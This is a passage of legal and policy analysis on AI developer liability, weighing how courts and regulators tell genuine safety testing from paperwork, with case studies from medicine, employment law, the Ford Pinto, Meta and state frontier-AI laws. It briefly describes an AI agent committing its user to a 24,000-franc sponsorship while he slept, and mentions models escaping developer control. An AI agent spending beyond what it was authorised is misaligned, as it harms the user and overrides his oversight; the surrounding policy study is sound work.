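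A doctor can write "discussed risks, patient understands" in a few seconds, whether the conversation lasted twenty minutes or never happened. Electronic records make this even easier, because the doctor can copy yesterday's note and change the date. The chart then looks more thorough, but the one new symptom may be hard to find among copied paragraphs that nobody has reviewed. If a copied note describes clear lungs on the day an X-ray showed pneumonia, the patient's lawyer can use it to cast doubt on every other entry.

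Electronic records can also make a false entry easier to expose. Most hospital systems keep an audit trail, a log of who opened or changed a record and when. If a doctor adds a warning to the notes the morning after a patient collapses, the audit trail shows when the doctor wrote it. A late entry can be innocent, since a doctor in an emergency treats the patient first and writes afterwards. But the doctor has to explain it, which is much harder if the doctor made the entry after a lawyer's letter arrived.

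AI developers could keep similar logs of their evaluations, showing when each test ran, on which version of the model, and who changed the passing score. In MacKenzie's terms, this would make convincing evidence cheaper for a company that did the work than for one that didn't. The logs would also expose a developer that ran five tests and published only the best result. But just as a medical audit trail can prove when a doctor typed a note without proving that the note is true, these logs could prove that Filer ran its tests before the launch without proving that the tests were any good.

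### Where AI differs

Courts might do better with AI than with medicine in one respect, because an expert can replay a conversation on two versions of a model. A court that used such replays would depend less on the developer's account of its own work than a malpractice court depends on the patient's chart.

In other respects, AI claims might be judged less accurately than malpractice claims. Studdert's reviewers could say what a competent surgeon would have done because surgeons have performed the same operations thousands of times and know how they usually turn out. An AI developer may release a model unlike any before it, and that model may be retired long before a claim ends. The malpractice claims in the sample took an average of five years from injury to closure. Reviewers of AI claims would also disagree more than doctors do, because the field hasn't agreed on what a good test is.

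A jury's mistake could also affect many more claims in AI cases than in malpractice. A malpractice insurer covers thousands of doctors whose cases are mostly unrelated, so a jury that misreads one chart affects one claim. Hundreds of claims against an AI developer may concern the same model and the same safety tests. If the first few juries believe a misleading report on those tests, the remaining plaintiffs will have to settle for less, and a developer that spent $2 million on the file will save many times that amount.

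## Whether judges and juries see through paper compliance

The best evidence that courts mistake paperwork for good conduct comes from employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by American employers but didn't require any particular policies or offices. Many employers wrote policies and set up grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices anyway. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that these structures were often symbolic, because they suggested to outsiders that an employer took the law seriously whether or not they changed how it treated people. For example, an employer could open an equal opportunity office but give it no authority over hiring.

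As employers copied one another, these structures became a normal part of a well-run company. Lawyers told their clients that the structures would protect them in court, then made the same argument to judges, who increasingly accepted it. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what judges think it requires. "Reasonable care" is also a vague standard, and AI developers already publish similar system cards and safety frameworks.

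*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students, each with at least 100 hours of training, coded how judges treated 45 kinds of structure, from harassment policies to employee handbooks. They recorded "deference" when a judge accepted a structure as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't.

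*Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case, shows how far deference can go. An employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, in her case the man she was accusing, and didn't promise to protect them from retaliation. The judge acknowledged the problem with the reporting rule but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the company.

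Deference became more common. It appeared in 20% to 30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to study who won. Employees won at least part of their case 43% of the time. By the study's estimates, an employee with that chance of winning would have only a 20% chance if the judge deferred to one structure without examining it, and a 19% chance if the judge examined it and found it adequate. An unexamined structure therefore helped an employer almost as much as one found adequate, and judges left about half of the relevant structures unexamined.

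These figures don't prove that deference caused employers to win. A judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the pattern also appeared when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was just as strong when judges ruled on employers' requests for summary judgment, where the law forbids them to draw inferences against the employee. But nobody checked which employers had discriminated, so the study can't show how many of these decisions were wrong.

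Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives. In AI cases, a chatbot's conversations are easier to observe than the care its developer took before launch. Deference is therefore a greater threat to a negligence claim about poor testing than to a product liability claim about what the chatbot did.

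The study also covers only judges, not juries. An experiment that Krieger and colleagues describe suggests ordinary people can make the same mistake. White people and men thought a hypothetical company was fairer if its description mentioned diversity programmes, even when they also read facts showing it had disadvantaged minorities and women.

The same problem exists outside employment law. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec argued that many areas of American law reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. The outward signs of such a programme are easy to copy, and courts and regulators struggle to judge after an accident whether it worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can buy the signs and keep breaking it. An honest company has to buy them too, in case something goes wrong. This is why Mender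 would need a file as well as real work in the credulous court described earlier.

Krawiec quotes a federal sentencing guideline under which failing to prevent an offence doesn't, by itself, show that a compliance programme was ineffective. That is sensible, since even a good programme sometimes fails. But it means a court needs another way to identify a bad programme, and the company wrote most of the documents the court will see.

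### What the other side can find out

A lawsuit also gives the plaintiff's lawyer a strong reason to check those documents against other evidence. Filer's minutes might record that its safety committee "reviewed all test results". In discovery, the lawyer could obtain the calendar entry for a ten-minute meeting, the budget that cut the testing team in half and an engineer's message objecting to the launch date. The lawyer could then question the committee's members under oath about what they read and whether they could have said no.

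Lawsuits can uncover what a company's paperwork leaves out, as a case against General Motors shows. After Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, her parents sued the company. An engineer working for their lawyer compared the car's ignition switch with a newer one and found that GM had changed the design, making the newer switch harder to knock out of position. GM had kept the same part number, so anyone relying on it would have missed the change. The GM engineer responsible for the switch denied under oath that he had approved a change, but a document with his signature later showed that he had. GM recalled more than two million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

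*Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel 2016) argues that courts have advantages over government agencies in producing information about precautions, because the two sides have opposing interests and similar amounts at stake, and lobbyists have less influence. The stakes are less equal in AI cases. A developer facing hundreds of similar claims has much more to lose from one bad verdict than a single family has to gain, so it can justify spending far more on experts. Lawyers who represent many of the families can partly make up for this by sharing costs.

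Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), use this kind of investigation as an argument for negligence. They begin with a puzzle from the 1990s, when doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied for strict liability even though it would have made malpractice claims easier to win. Doctors' insurance usually pays the damages, but it can't restore their reputations. Future patients can learn from a negligence verdict that a doctor fell below the profession's standards, but from a strict liability verdict they learn only that a patient was harmed.

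According to their theory, a negligence case therefore punishes a careless company twice, through damages and through lost business. A damning document leads to lost business only if enough people hear about it, believe it, and blame the company's character or competence rather than bad luck. A court can help at each stage by uncovering the facts, giving journalists a story and adding its authority to the conclusion.

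Ramakrishnan accepts part of this argument and cites research showing that plaintiffs' lawyers have helped bring about car recalls. But he doesn't think it justifies making plaintiffs prove carelessness in detail when a model has plainly malfunctioned. He considers it morally questionable to impose extra costs and uncertainty on someone with a strong claim so that the public can learn more. He also expects plaintiffs to investigate anyway, because juries tend to award punitive damages and more for pain and suffering when a company behaved badly. As evidence, he points to the lawsuits alleging that OpenAI overruled its safety staff.

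Those lawsuits only weakly support his prediction, because the families filed them without knowing whether a court would excuse them from proving carelessness. His point about damages is stronger, at least for deaths and serious injuries. Someone with a $20,000 loss would have little reason to pay for a long investigation if the model's behaviour alone were enough to prove the case.

The reputational argument also depends on courts reaching the right answer. If the credulous court cleared Filer, customers would have an official reason to trust Filer. In the $1 billion example, a developer judged by that court has a 1% chance of causing the disaster and losing the case if it relies on paperwork alone, and a 0.2% chance if it also does the real work. Doing both costs $12 million more overall, so the real work would pay for itself only if losing the case cost the developer at least $1.5 billion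 in future business.

Strict liability may also be more informative about AI than Jacob and Shapira suggest. One verdict against a surgeon reveals little, since the patient may have been unlucky. But if Mender and Filer have similar numbers of users, two verdicts against one company and ten against the other would be good evidence of which chatbot is safer. Customers would learn this without anyone interpreting Filer's minutes, provided the cases didn't end in secret settlements.

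### Why AI cases may be harder

Independent experts are scarce. An academic who has never worked for an AI company may still depend on one for research grants, free computing or access to unreleased models. Testifying against the company could put that support and a future job at risk. The defence can question a plaintiff's expert about fees in front of the jury, but jurors never hear from better-qualified researchers who turned the case down.

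The shortage is less serious for some questions. A psychiatrist can judge whether a chatbot's replies were dangerous to someone with delusions, and a statistician can explain why the best of five test scores is misleading. Neither needs to have trained a frontier model. A plaintiff who says the developer should have used a different alignment method will have much more trouble finding an expert who is both qualified and independent.

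Judges can appoint neutral experts, though American judges seldom do. In 1996, the judge overseeing the federal breast implant lawsuits appointed a panel of four scientists, who took about two years to report that the evidence didn't link implants to the diseases in question. An AI developer might release several new models in that time, but a panel could still examine the model at issue if the developer had kept a copy.

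The plaintiff's expert also has to satisfy the judge before speaking to a jury. The leading federal case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), concerned two children with birth defects whose mothers had taken a drug for nausea during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and new analyses of old data, but published studies of patients had found no link. The US Supreme Court told trial judges to check whether an expert's reasoning is reliable, using questions such as those about testing and error rates described earlier. In 1999, the court extended this duty to testimony from engineers and other technical experts.

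When *Daubert* returned to the appeal court, the judges excluded the children's experts, partly because none had based their testimony on research done independently of the lawsuit. That reasoning could favour AI developers, because their evaluations usually predate the injury, while a plaintiff's expert may have to design a test for the case. A judge should give this difference little weight if the expert publishes every prompt and the developer can run the same test. Developers' experts face the same rules, but excluding a plaintiff's expert often ends the case, while excluding the developer's expert only weakens the defence.

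Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, favours plaintiffs. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have taken a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who knew a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent. Krieger and colleagues cite research finding that judges have this bias too.

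Hindsight could make Mender's failure to prevent the two injuries look like an obvious oversight. If jurors condemn every developer whose model hurts someone, careful work does less to improve a developer's chances in court. Records from before the accident are one of the few remedies for this bias, because they can show jurors how small the risk looked at the time. That gives Mender a good reason to keep better notes, but it also makes Filer's file more useful to Filer, because jurors may not know whether the tests behind a reassuring estimate were any good.

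Secrecy can stop the facts from spreading even after a plaintiff finds them. A judge may issue a protective order that bars the plaintiff's lawyers from sharing the developer's documents, and a developer may pay extra for a confidential settlement. The Meltons settled with GM confidentially in September 2013, months before the recall. Jacob and Shapira want judges to consider the public value of the information before they grant protective orders or enforce secret settlements. Coordinating the California cases against OpenAI may help the families, since their lawyers can share much of the evidence, but it won't necessarily help the public.

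Some critics of AI liability think judges and juries can't tell real safety work from paperwork, because trials have never been a good way to settle complex technical questions. They argue that a developer can always describe its safety measures as reasonable, and that a court won't have the expertise to disagree. Malpractice payments partly answer this objection because they follow medical errors fairly closely, but AI has no settled professional practice to guide a court.

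The critics are most convincing about cases that depend on research strategy, such as whether a developer should have spent more on interpretability, and much less so about cases where jurors can read the conversations and an expert can count the failures. Their objection also applies mainly to negligence, not strict liability. It is unclear whether regulators would do better without good access to the models, since Krawiec thinks they have the same trouble judging compliance programmes.

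### Questions that separate work from paper

Jurors who can't evaluate an alignment method can still find out how a company used its tests. A company selling a companion chatbot might, for example, hand over the following record in discovery.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The safety team writes 400 long test conversations with simulated users who have delusions. It sets a limit of 8 failures and says the head of safety can delay the launch. |
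| 17 March | The model fails 26 conversations. |
| 18 March | The release committee's minutes read: "Results discussed. Risk accepted." |
| 19 March | The product team tests the model on 300 single messages. It fails one. |
| 21 March | The company launches the chatbot. Its system card reports only the second test. |
| 9 May | The company releases a retrained model, which fails 7 of the original 400 conversations. |

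The entry for 3 March suggests that the result could have stopped the release, because it lists a limit and a person with the power to act. But the model failed more than three times as many conversations as the limit allowed, and the company launched it four days later. Obeying a stopping rule may cost a company weeks of revenue, even if writing an impressive one costs almost nothing, so the plaintiff's lawyer should ask who overruled the head of safety and whether a test had ever delayed a launch.

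The lawyer should also ask who chose each test, and when. The safety team wrote the long conversations before anyone knew how the model would do. The product team chose the single messages after the model had failed, two days before its own launch. The single-message score is accurate, but it is weak evidence of how the chatbot responds when someone with delusions talks to it for hours.

If the company's logs show that in March it launched the same version that had failed, then it changed nothing after the bad result. In May, it retrained the model and repeated the original test, which looks much more like real safety work. The drop from 26 failures to 7 may still exaggerate the improvement, because the engineers could have trained the model on conversations very similar to those in the test.

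To check, the lawyer needs to know whether an outsider can repeat the test. This company kept both versions of the model, so the plaintiff's expert writes 2,000 new conversations of the same kind and runs them on each. The March version fails 132 and the May version fails 88. The retraining therefore made a real difference, but it prevented only about a third of the failures, whereas the company's own figures suggested nearly three quarters.

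A user harmed by the chatbot in April could prove that the company had ignored its own limit. But if the user's lawyer argued only that the company should have retrained the model before launch, a court could reply that retraining would probably not have prevented this injury, since it prevented only one failure in three. The lawyer would do better to argue that the company should have kept the chatbot off the market until it met the limit.

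A user harmed in June would have a harder negligence case, because by then the company had found the problem and reduced it. The user's lawyer would have to argue that the company should have checked the repair with new conversations or withdrawn the chatbot. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay both users if its chatbot caused their injuries.

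## When testing creates evidence against the developer

The company selling the companion chatbot would be harder to sue if its safety team had never written the 400 test conversations. The 26 failures are good evidence that the company did real safety work, but also the best evidence against it. A developer that expects lawsuits may therefore avoid tests that might reveal failures.

The plaintiff's lawyer obtains the bad test result in discovery, along with everyone's messages about it. The result proves that the company knew of the danger by 17 March, four days before the launch. It also helps prove causation, because it shows that the model can behave as the victim describes. Because the company launched the model anyway, a jury may find that it consciously disregarded the risk and award punitive damages.

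### How Ford's crash tests reached a jury

This happened in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981). In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank burst and the car caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger, survived with severe burns.

Ford had crash-tested the design before selling it. A rear impact at 21 miles an hour pushed the tank forward and punctured it, while modified versions passed similar tests. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have protected the tank in a rear collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour with a car the size of the one that hit Gray's. That car was travelling at 28 to 37 miles an hour. The evidence about cheap fixes made Ford look callous and also suggested that a fix would probably have prevented the fire.

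Ford's engineers had sent the test results to the executives who approved the car. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run crash testing, told the jury that management went ahead with the car because leaving out or delaying the fixes saved money. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced judgment.

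Without the crash tests, Grimshaw could still have shown that the tank was badly placed, so Ford's knowledge mattered mainly to the punitive award. That award was small compared with the cost of the repairs. According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), regulators estimated that a later recall would cover 1.4 million cars. At $15.30 per car, the repairs would have cost about $21 million, more than three times what Ford owed Grimshaw and Gray's family together. But Ford faced more than a hundred lawsuits over rear-end crashes in Pintos, so its total bill was much larger.

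In 1991, the law professor Gary Schwartz (not the Schwartz who wrote *Legal Error*) investigated the popular story that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay for deaths than to fix the Pinto. According to WardsAuto's summary of his findings, the famous memo concerned rollovers in American cars generally, not rear-end fires in Pintos. Ford meant it for regulators, who themselves put a value on human life, and it didn't discuss the cost of lawsuits.

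Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous. *Polishing up the Pinto* reports his figures of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos each year, compared with 7.3 per million for small cars generally. Another analysis he discussed found that the Pinto's death rate in rear-end fires was about a fifth higher than that of other small cars, though he warned that the comparison was unreliable. His correction removes the memo as evidence against Ford, but Ford's managers still had crash tests showing that the tank was weak.

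His research also suggests why companies avoid writing down what they know. Two weeks before Grimshaw's case went to the jury, *Barker v. Lull* had established that a design's benefits must outweigh its dangers. Schwartz thought many companies were reluctant to make that comparison because jurors found it unconscionable. An AI engineer who works out that a filter would cost $3 million a year and prevent one suicide has done what the law requires, but a plaintiff's lawyer could show the jury that calculation as evidence against the company.

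### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta, which owns Instagram, employed researchers to study how its products affected teenagers. In 2021, a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave some of their work to journalists and Congress. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023 and used its research to argue that the company had known about harm it played down in public.

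Court filings made public in November 2025 described another Meta study, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed and less lonely. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta then abandoned the research, while Meta said the study's method was flawed. In August 2026, Meta reached what Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark settlement with state attorneys general. The settlement left no finding on how much the research counted, but the research gave the states evidence that a company without researchers would not have produced.

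The eight states that sued OpenAI in October are using similar evidence. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite warnings from whistleblowers and the company's own admissions about an incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Other developers could respond by fixing problems faster or by hiring fewer people who might find them.

### Why a company might choose not to know

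The same temptation exists in the chemical industry. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research at all, and partly blamed tort law. To win a lawsuit, someone who develops cancer decades after using a product needs research showing that the product can cause cancer, and usually only the manufacturer can do that research. A manufacturer that does none leaves the victim without a case, while one that finds a danger has supplied the missing evidence. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance" combined with a "penalty for knowledge".

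Some uncertainty is unavoidable because scientists can't deliberately test a suspect chemical on people. Wagner objects that courts also make victims bear the uncertainty that ordinary testing would have removed. Manufacturers also can't count on being rewarded for thorough testing. Some states excuse a manufacturer that did state-of-the-art research, but if a jury decides that the research fell slightly short, the company loses this defence and the plaintiff can still use its bad results against it.

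The law professor Margaret Berger made a similar argument in the same year. Ramakrishnan cites her for the point that a company can have sound financial reasons not to test its products or publish what it finds. He thinks the temptation is probably greater for AI developers, because regulators push the makers of many other dangerous products to test them.

The argument fits some AI harms much better than others. Wagner writes about harm that takes years to appear, and notes that the problem may not arise when an injury follows immediately or has a clear cause. If a chatbot teaches someone to hide an eating disorder, an expert can read the conversation and replay it, so the developer gains little by not testing. A chatbot that makes its users slightly lonelier over two years is more like a chemical, because no single user could prove what caused the loneliness without a large study, and the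 developer is best placed to run one.

AI developers are more likely to avoid particular questions than to avoid testing altogether, because they have to know what their models can do in order to sell them. A developer might measure its model's coding ability every day but never study whether its heaviest users are losing sleep.

### Which rule discourages testing more

Ramakrishnan finds that each rule is worse than the other in one respect. Under negligence, a developer can use its testing to show diligence, but a record of known dangers that it didn't fix helps to prove fault. Under strict liability, bad results can still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that the model causes harm becomes more expensive for the developer because it can no longer defend itself by showing that it was careful.

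Suppose there is a 20% chance that a chatbot has a flaw that would slowly cause $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw, and a $10 million repair would prevent half the harm. Running the test and repairing any flaw it reveals would cut society's total expected cost from $20 million to $13 million. But the test would also give victims the evidence to prove causation for any remaining harm. The negligence column below uses the accurate court from earlier, which holds careless developers liable 90% of the time and careful ones 10% of the time, and assumes that the court treats a failure to test as careless.

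| Developer's expected cost, $ million | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test, and victims can trace 5% of the harm | 1 | 0.9 |
| Don't test, and victims can trace all of the harm | 20 | 18 |
| Test, and repair any flaw | 13 | 4 |
| Test, and leave any flaw alone | 21 | 19 |

If victims can prove little without the test, not testing is the cheapest choice under both rules. Testing and repairing cost the developer $12 million more than not testing under strict liability, but only about $3 million more under negligence. Testing becomes worthwhile under strict liability if victims could trace more than 65% of the harm without the test, while under negligence 22% is enough. These figures support Ramakrishnan's view that replacing negligence with strict liability could make this problem worse.

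Negligence has this advantage only if courts blame developers for not testing. If courts found at most one in five developers who didn't test negligent, testing would never cost a developer less than not testing, even if victims could trace all of the harm. This is a real danger in California, where the court in *Valentine v. Baxter* refused to treat a failure to test as a wrong in itself.

The last row leaves out punitive damages, which would make ignoring a bad result even more expensive. Once the developer has the result, both rules give it a strong reason to repair the flaw. Under strict liability, for example, the $10 million repair would save it $50 million in damages. The perverse incentive comes earlier, when the developer decides whether to look for the flaw.

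### Usage logs and open weights

A test can show that a model can cause a certain kind of harm, but a victim also has to prove that the model caused their particular injury. A log of what the model did is often the best evidence of that. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would make such logs the main evidence in cases about AI agents. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A complete log would show whether the agent had asked him to confirm the payment.

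Publishing a model's weights removes this evidence, but as Ramakrishnan points out, a negligence court may find the release careless. Suppose that publishing doubles the expected harm from $10 million to $20 million but cuts the share of harm that victims can trace from 80% to 10%. Under strict liability, publishing saves the developer $6 million. Under negligence, it costs the developer $1 million more if the accurate court considers publishing careless and not publishing careful.

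Negligence loses this advantage if victims can rarely identify the model that harmed them. If they could trace only 4% of the harm, publishing would be slightly cheaper under negligence too, because a court can't hold a developer liable for a careless release unless someone can show that the developer's model did the damage.

Releasing a model's weights makes it harder for the developer to stay ignorant of problems by not testing. Outside researchers can run tests that the developer would rather avoid, and a plaintiff's expert can examine the model without asking the developer for access.

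### Protecting repairs and test results

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after their injury to prove negligence or a product defect. Without such a rule, fixing a model could look like an admission of fault. In a federal court, a user harmed by the companion chatbot in April couldn't use the retraining in May to prove that the March version was defective. The judge could still admit evidence of the retraining for another purpose, such as showing that a repair was feasible if the company denied it.

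California's narrower rule bars using later repairs to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court held in 1974 that it doesn't apply to strict product liability claims. The court doubted that a mass manufacturer would risk more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to keep a repair out of evidence. That reasoning applies to a chatbot with millions of users, since its developer has a strong reason to repair it anyway.

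Neither rule does much to encourage testing, because both cover the repair in May but not the March test result that showed it was needed. Federal courts have often admitted even post-accident tests and reports, because an investigation is not itself a repair.

Legal privilege can protect the test result. It generally lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made for the purpose of legal advice, so a developer might ask its lawyers to commission the red-teaming. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, and judges may refuse to extend it to work the company would have done anyway. After hackers stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers arranged for a security company to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, finding that it would have commissioned a similar one even without the threat of lawsuits.

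Companies can also abuse privilege to suppress research. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that Meta couldn't withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers. The judge applied an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had deleted any findings.

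Stronger privilege would reduce developers' legal risk from testing but wouldn't necessarily make users safer. If the test in the example stayed secret, victims could still trace only 5% of the harm. Under strict liability, the $10 million repair would save the developer just $2.5 million in liability, so it would have little reason to fix a flaw it knew about.

### Making ignorance more expensive

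Courts could also treat a missing log as evidence against the developer. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, American federal judges can already tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. That rule doesn't help if the company never kept records. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that when a log is missing, courts should presume what the victim needed the log to prove, unless the defendant shows otherwise. Yao would make detailed logging part of the care that courts expect from a developer.

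These proposals suit agents that run on the developer's own servers, where logging is usually cheap. They work badly for open-weight models, because the developer can't record what strangers do with them, so it might have to pay for an attack that someone carried out with a rival's model. Keeping conversations about suicide for years would also endanger users' privacy. A fairer presumption would apply only if the developer could reasonably have kept the log, and only to the fact that the log would have settled.

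Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that loses a case if it hadn't taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or hadn't hired independent experts to investigate such risks. They could also make directors and officers pay personally if a developer without independent investigators caused a catastrophe. But he doubts changes like these would be enough.

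The example suggests he is right, because the plaintiff has to win before any extra damages apply. If victims can trace only 5% of the harm, total damages under strict liability would have to reach thirteen times the compensation before testing cost the developer no more than not testing. Under negligence, they would have to reach about four and a half times the compensation.

Wagner's later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", which uses tort law to make companies produce the missing research. Wagner's original proposal would change who has to prove causation. If a manufacturer hadn't done minimal testing, a court would presume that its product had caused the victim's illness, as long as the product plausibly could have. A manufacturer that had tested comprehensively and found little risk would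 be immune, even if later tests revealed a danger. In the example, the presumption could raise the cost of ignorance under strict liability from $1 million to as much as $20 million, which would make testing worthwhile.

In *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* (1998), Pierce objects that courts would struggle just as much to decide whether a company had tested enough. He imagines a man with cancer who drank coffee and orange juice every morning. Both contain substances that cause cancer in animals, so the man could sue the companies that sold them, and their only real defence would be that their testing was adequate. Adequate testing might mean a laboratory test costing less than $10,000, or something closer to the $231 million Pierce cites as the average cost of getting a new drug approved.

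This objection is weak when someone is hurt after a single disturbing conversation, because few other products could be responsible. It is much stronger for harms that develop slowly, where developers gain most from ignorance. Someone who became depressed over two years may have used a dozen apps, and could sue every developer whose testing a jury might find inadequate.

Wagner wanted a panel of scientists to define minimal testing, and expected the requirement to begin with one or two short laboratory studies. Developers would know what they had to do under a fixed requirement, but if the one for chatbots were that light, Filer could meet it with fifty easy prompts. Wagner also accepts that tort law would give a manufacturer with a bad preliminary result little reason to investigate further.

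## Statutes, safe harbours and insurance that specify the safety work

Wagner's panel of scientists would have told manufacturers in advance which tests to run. Legislatures and insurers can similarly specify safety work for AI developers. A jury then doesn't have to decide years later what a careful company would have done, but a developer may do only the specified work. How tempting that is depends on whether outsiders examine a published document, a procedure inside the company, an independent tester's findings or the harm itself.

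### Laws about published frameworks

Three American states have enacted safety laws for frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). They single out developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (KPMG, 2026).

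Under SB 53, these large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce the risk and who is responsible. They must follow the framework and publish a report with each new frontier model. But each developer decides which tests to run and how much risk is too much, because the law doesn't specify either.

Filer could easily comply with SB 53 by promising to run fifty easy prompts and hold a committee meeting, then doing both. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so it might well allow Filer's report.

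The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. Disclosure works better for investors, who can sell their shares, than for someone injured by a weapon that a model helped to design. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument has some merit, because a law passed in 2024 might have required only the kind of single-prompt test on which GPT-4o did well.

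New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments dropped that ban and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, brought the law closer to California's. The ban would have let the state ask whether a model was safe enough to release, a decision that a framework law leaves to the developer.

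The penalties are also small. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the state laws cap them at between $1 million and $3 million. In the $1 billion example, a penalty of that size might persuade a developer to spend $2 million on paperwork, but not $20 million on real safety work.

### Frameworks as evidence in later lawsuits

A published framework could matter more in court than to a regulator. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards have legal force, because courts can treat them as evidence of reasonable care in negligence cases. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests in its guidance that developers have a plan for halting any system that poses unacceptable risks. Kierans and colleagues conclude that companies without such a plan are probably already breaching their duty of care.

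That conclusion is too strong. A court could give the guidance some weight, but NIST describes it as voluntary, and a plaintiff would still have to show that a company with a plan would have used it in time. A company's own framework is better evidence because the company chose the promises in it and SB 53 requires the company to keep them.

SB 53 may also preserve useful evidence. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years, and a plaintiff could request it in discovery.

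These laws offer much less to someone in the Raines' position. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that Illinois's frameworks cover mass casualties or large-scale damage from weapons, autonomous attacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. A developer could follow such a framework fully without testing how its chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager. Even a breach might not help the family, because the law was meant to prevent other kinds of harm.

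Frameworks may also become more alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement them, and Crowell & Moring describe a voluntary industry framework designed to match the three state laws. If most developers make the same promises, a plaintiff can easily spot one that promised less. But a developer that made the usual promises can cite industry custom in its defence.

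### Independent audits

Illinois will also require audits from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Dunne notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) that no other American jurisdiction requires them. The NYU Stern Center reports that New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

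The Illinois auditors will check each year whether a company follows its own framework. Suppose Mender promises to run 5,000 long test conversations before every release, and Filer promises to hold a review meeting. If Mender launches even once after only 4,800 conversations, the auditor reports a violation, while Filer passes every year by holding its meeting. Such an audit makes promises harder to break, but it also gives Mender's lawyers a reason to recommend promising less.

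Kierans and colleagues want deeper audits. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that companies could follow formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". To avoid this in AI, they would have developers record unexpected abilities that appear during training and explain why they accepted particular risks. Outside auditors would examine models during development, and independent safety boards could halt the work.

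One of their models is DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. It requires a record linking each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the test that verifies it, so an inspector can trace any requirement to its code and test. An AI model has no line of code that makes it refuse to help a stalker, so its auditor would have to test the behaviour directly, preferably with new conversations like those the plaintiff's expert wrote for the companion chatbot.

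The auditor also needs to be independent of the developer. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution.

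Smoke is much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive people, so AI auditors could make honest mistakes even under those rules. But the experiment shows that an audit can change what a company does as well as what it files. It also suggests that Illinois should give as much attention to who hires the auditors as to what they check.
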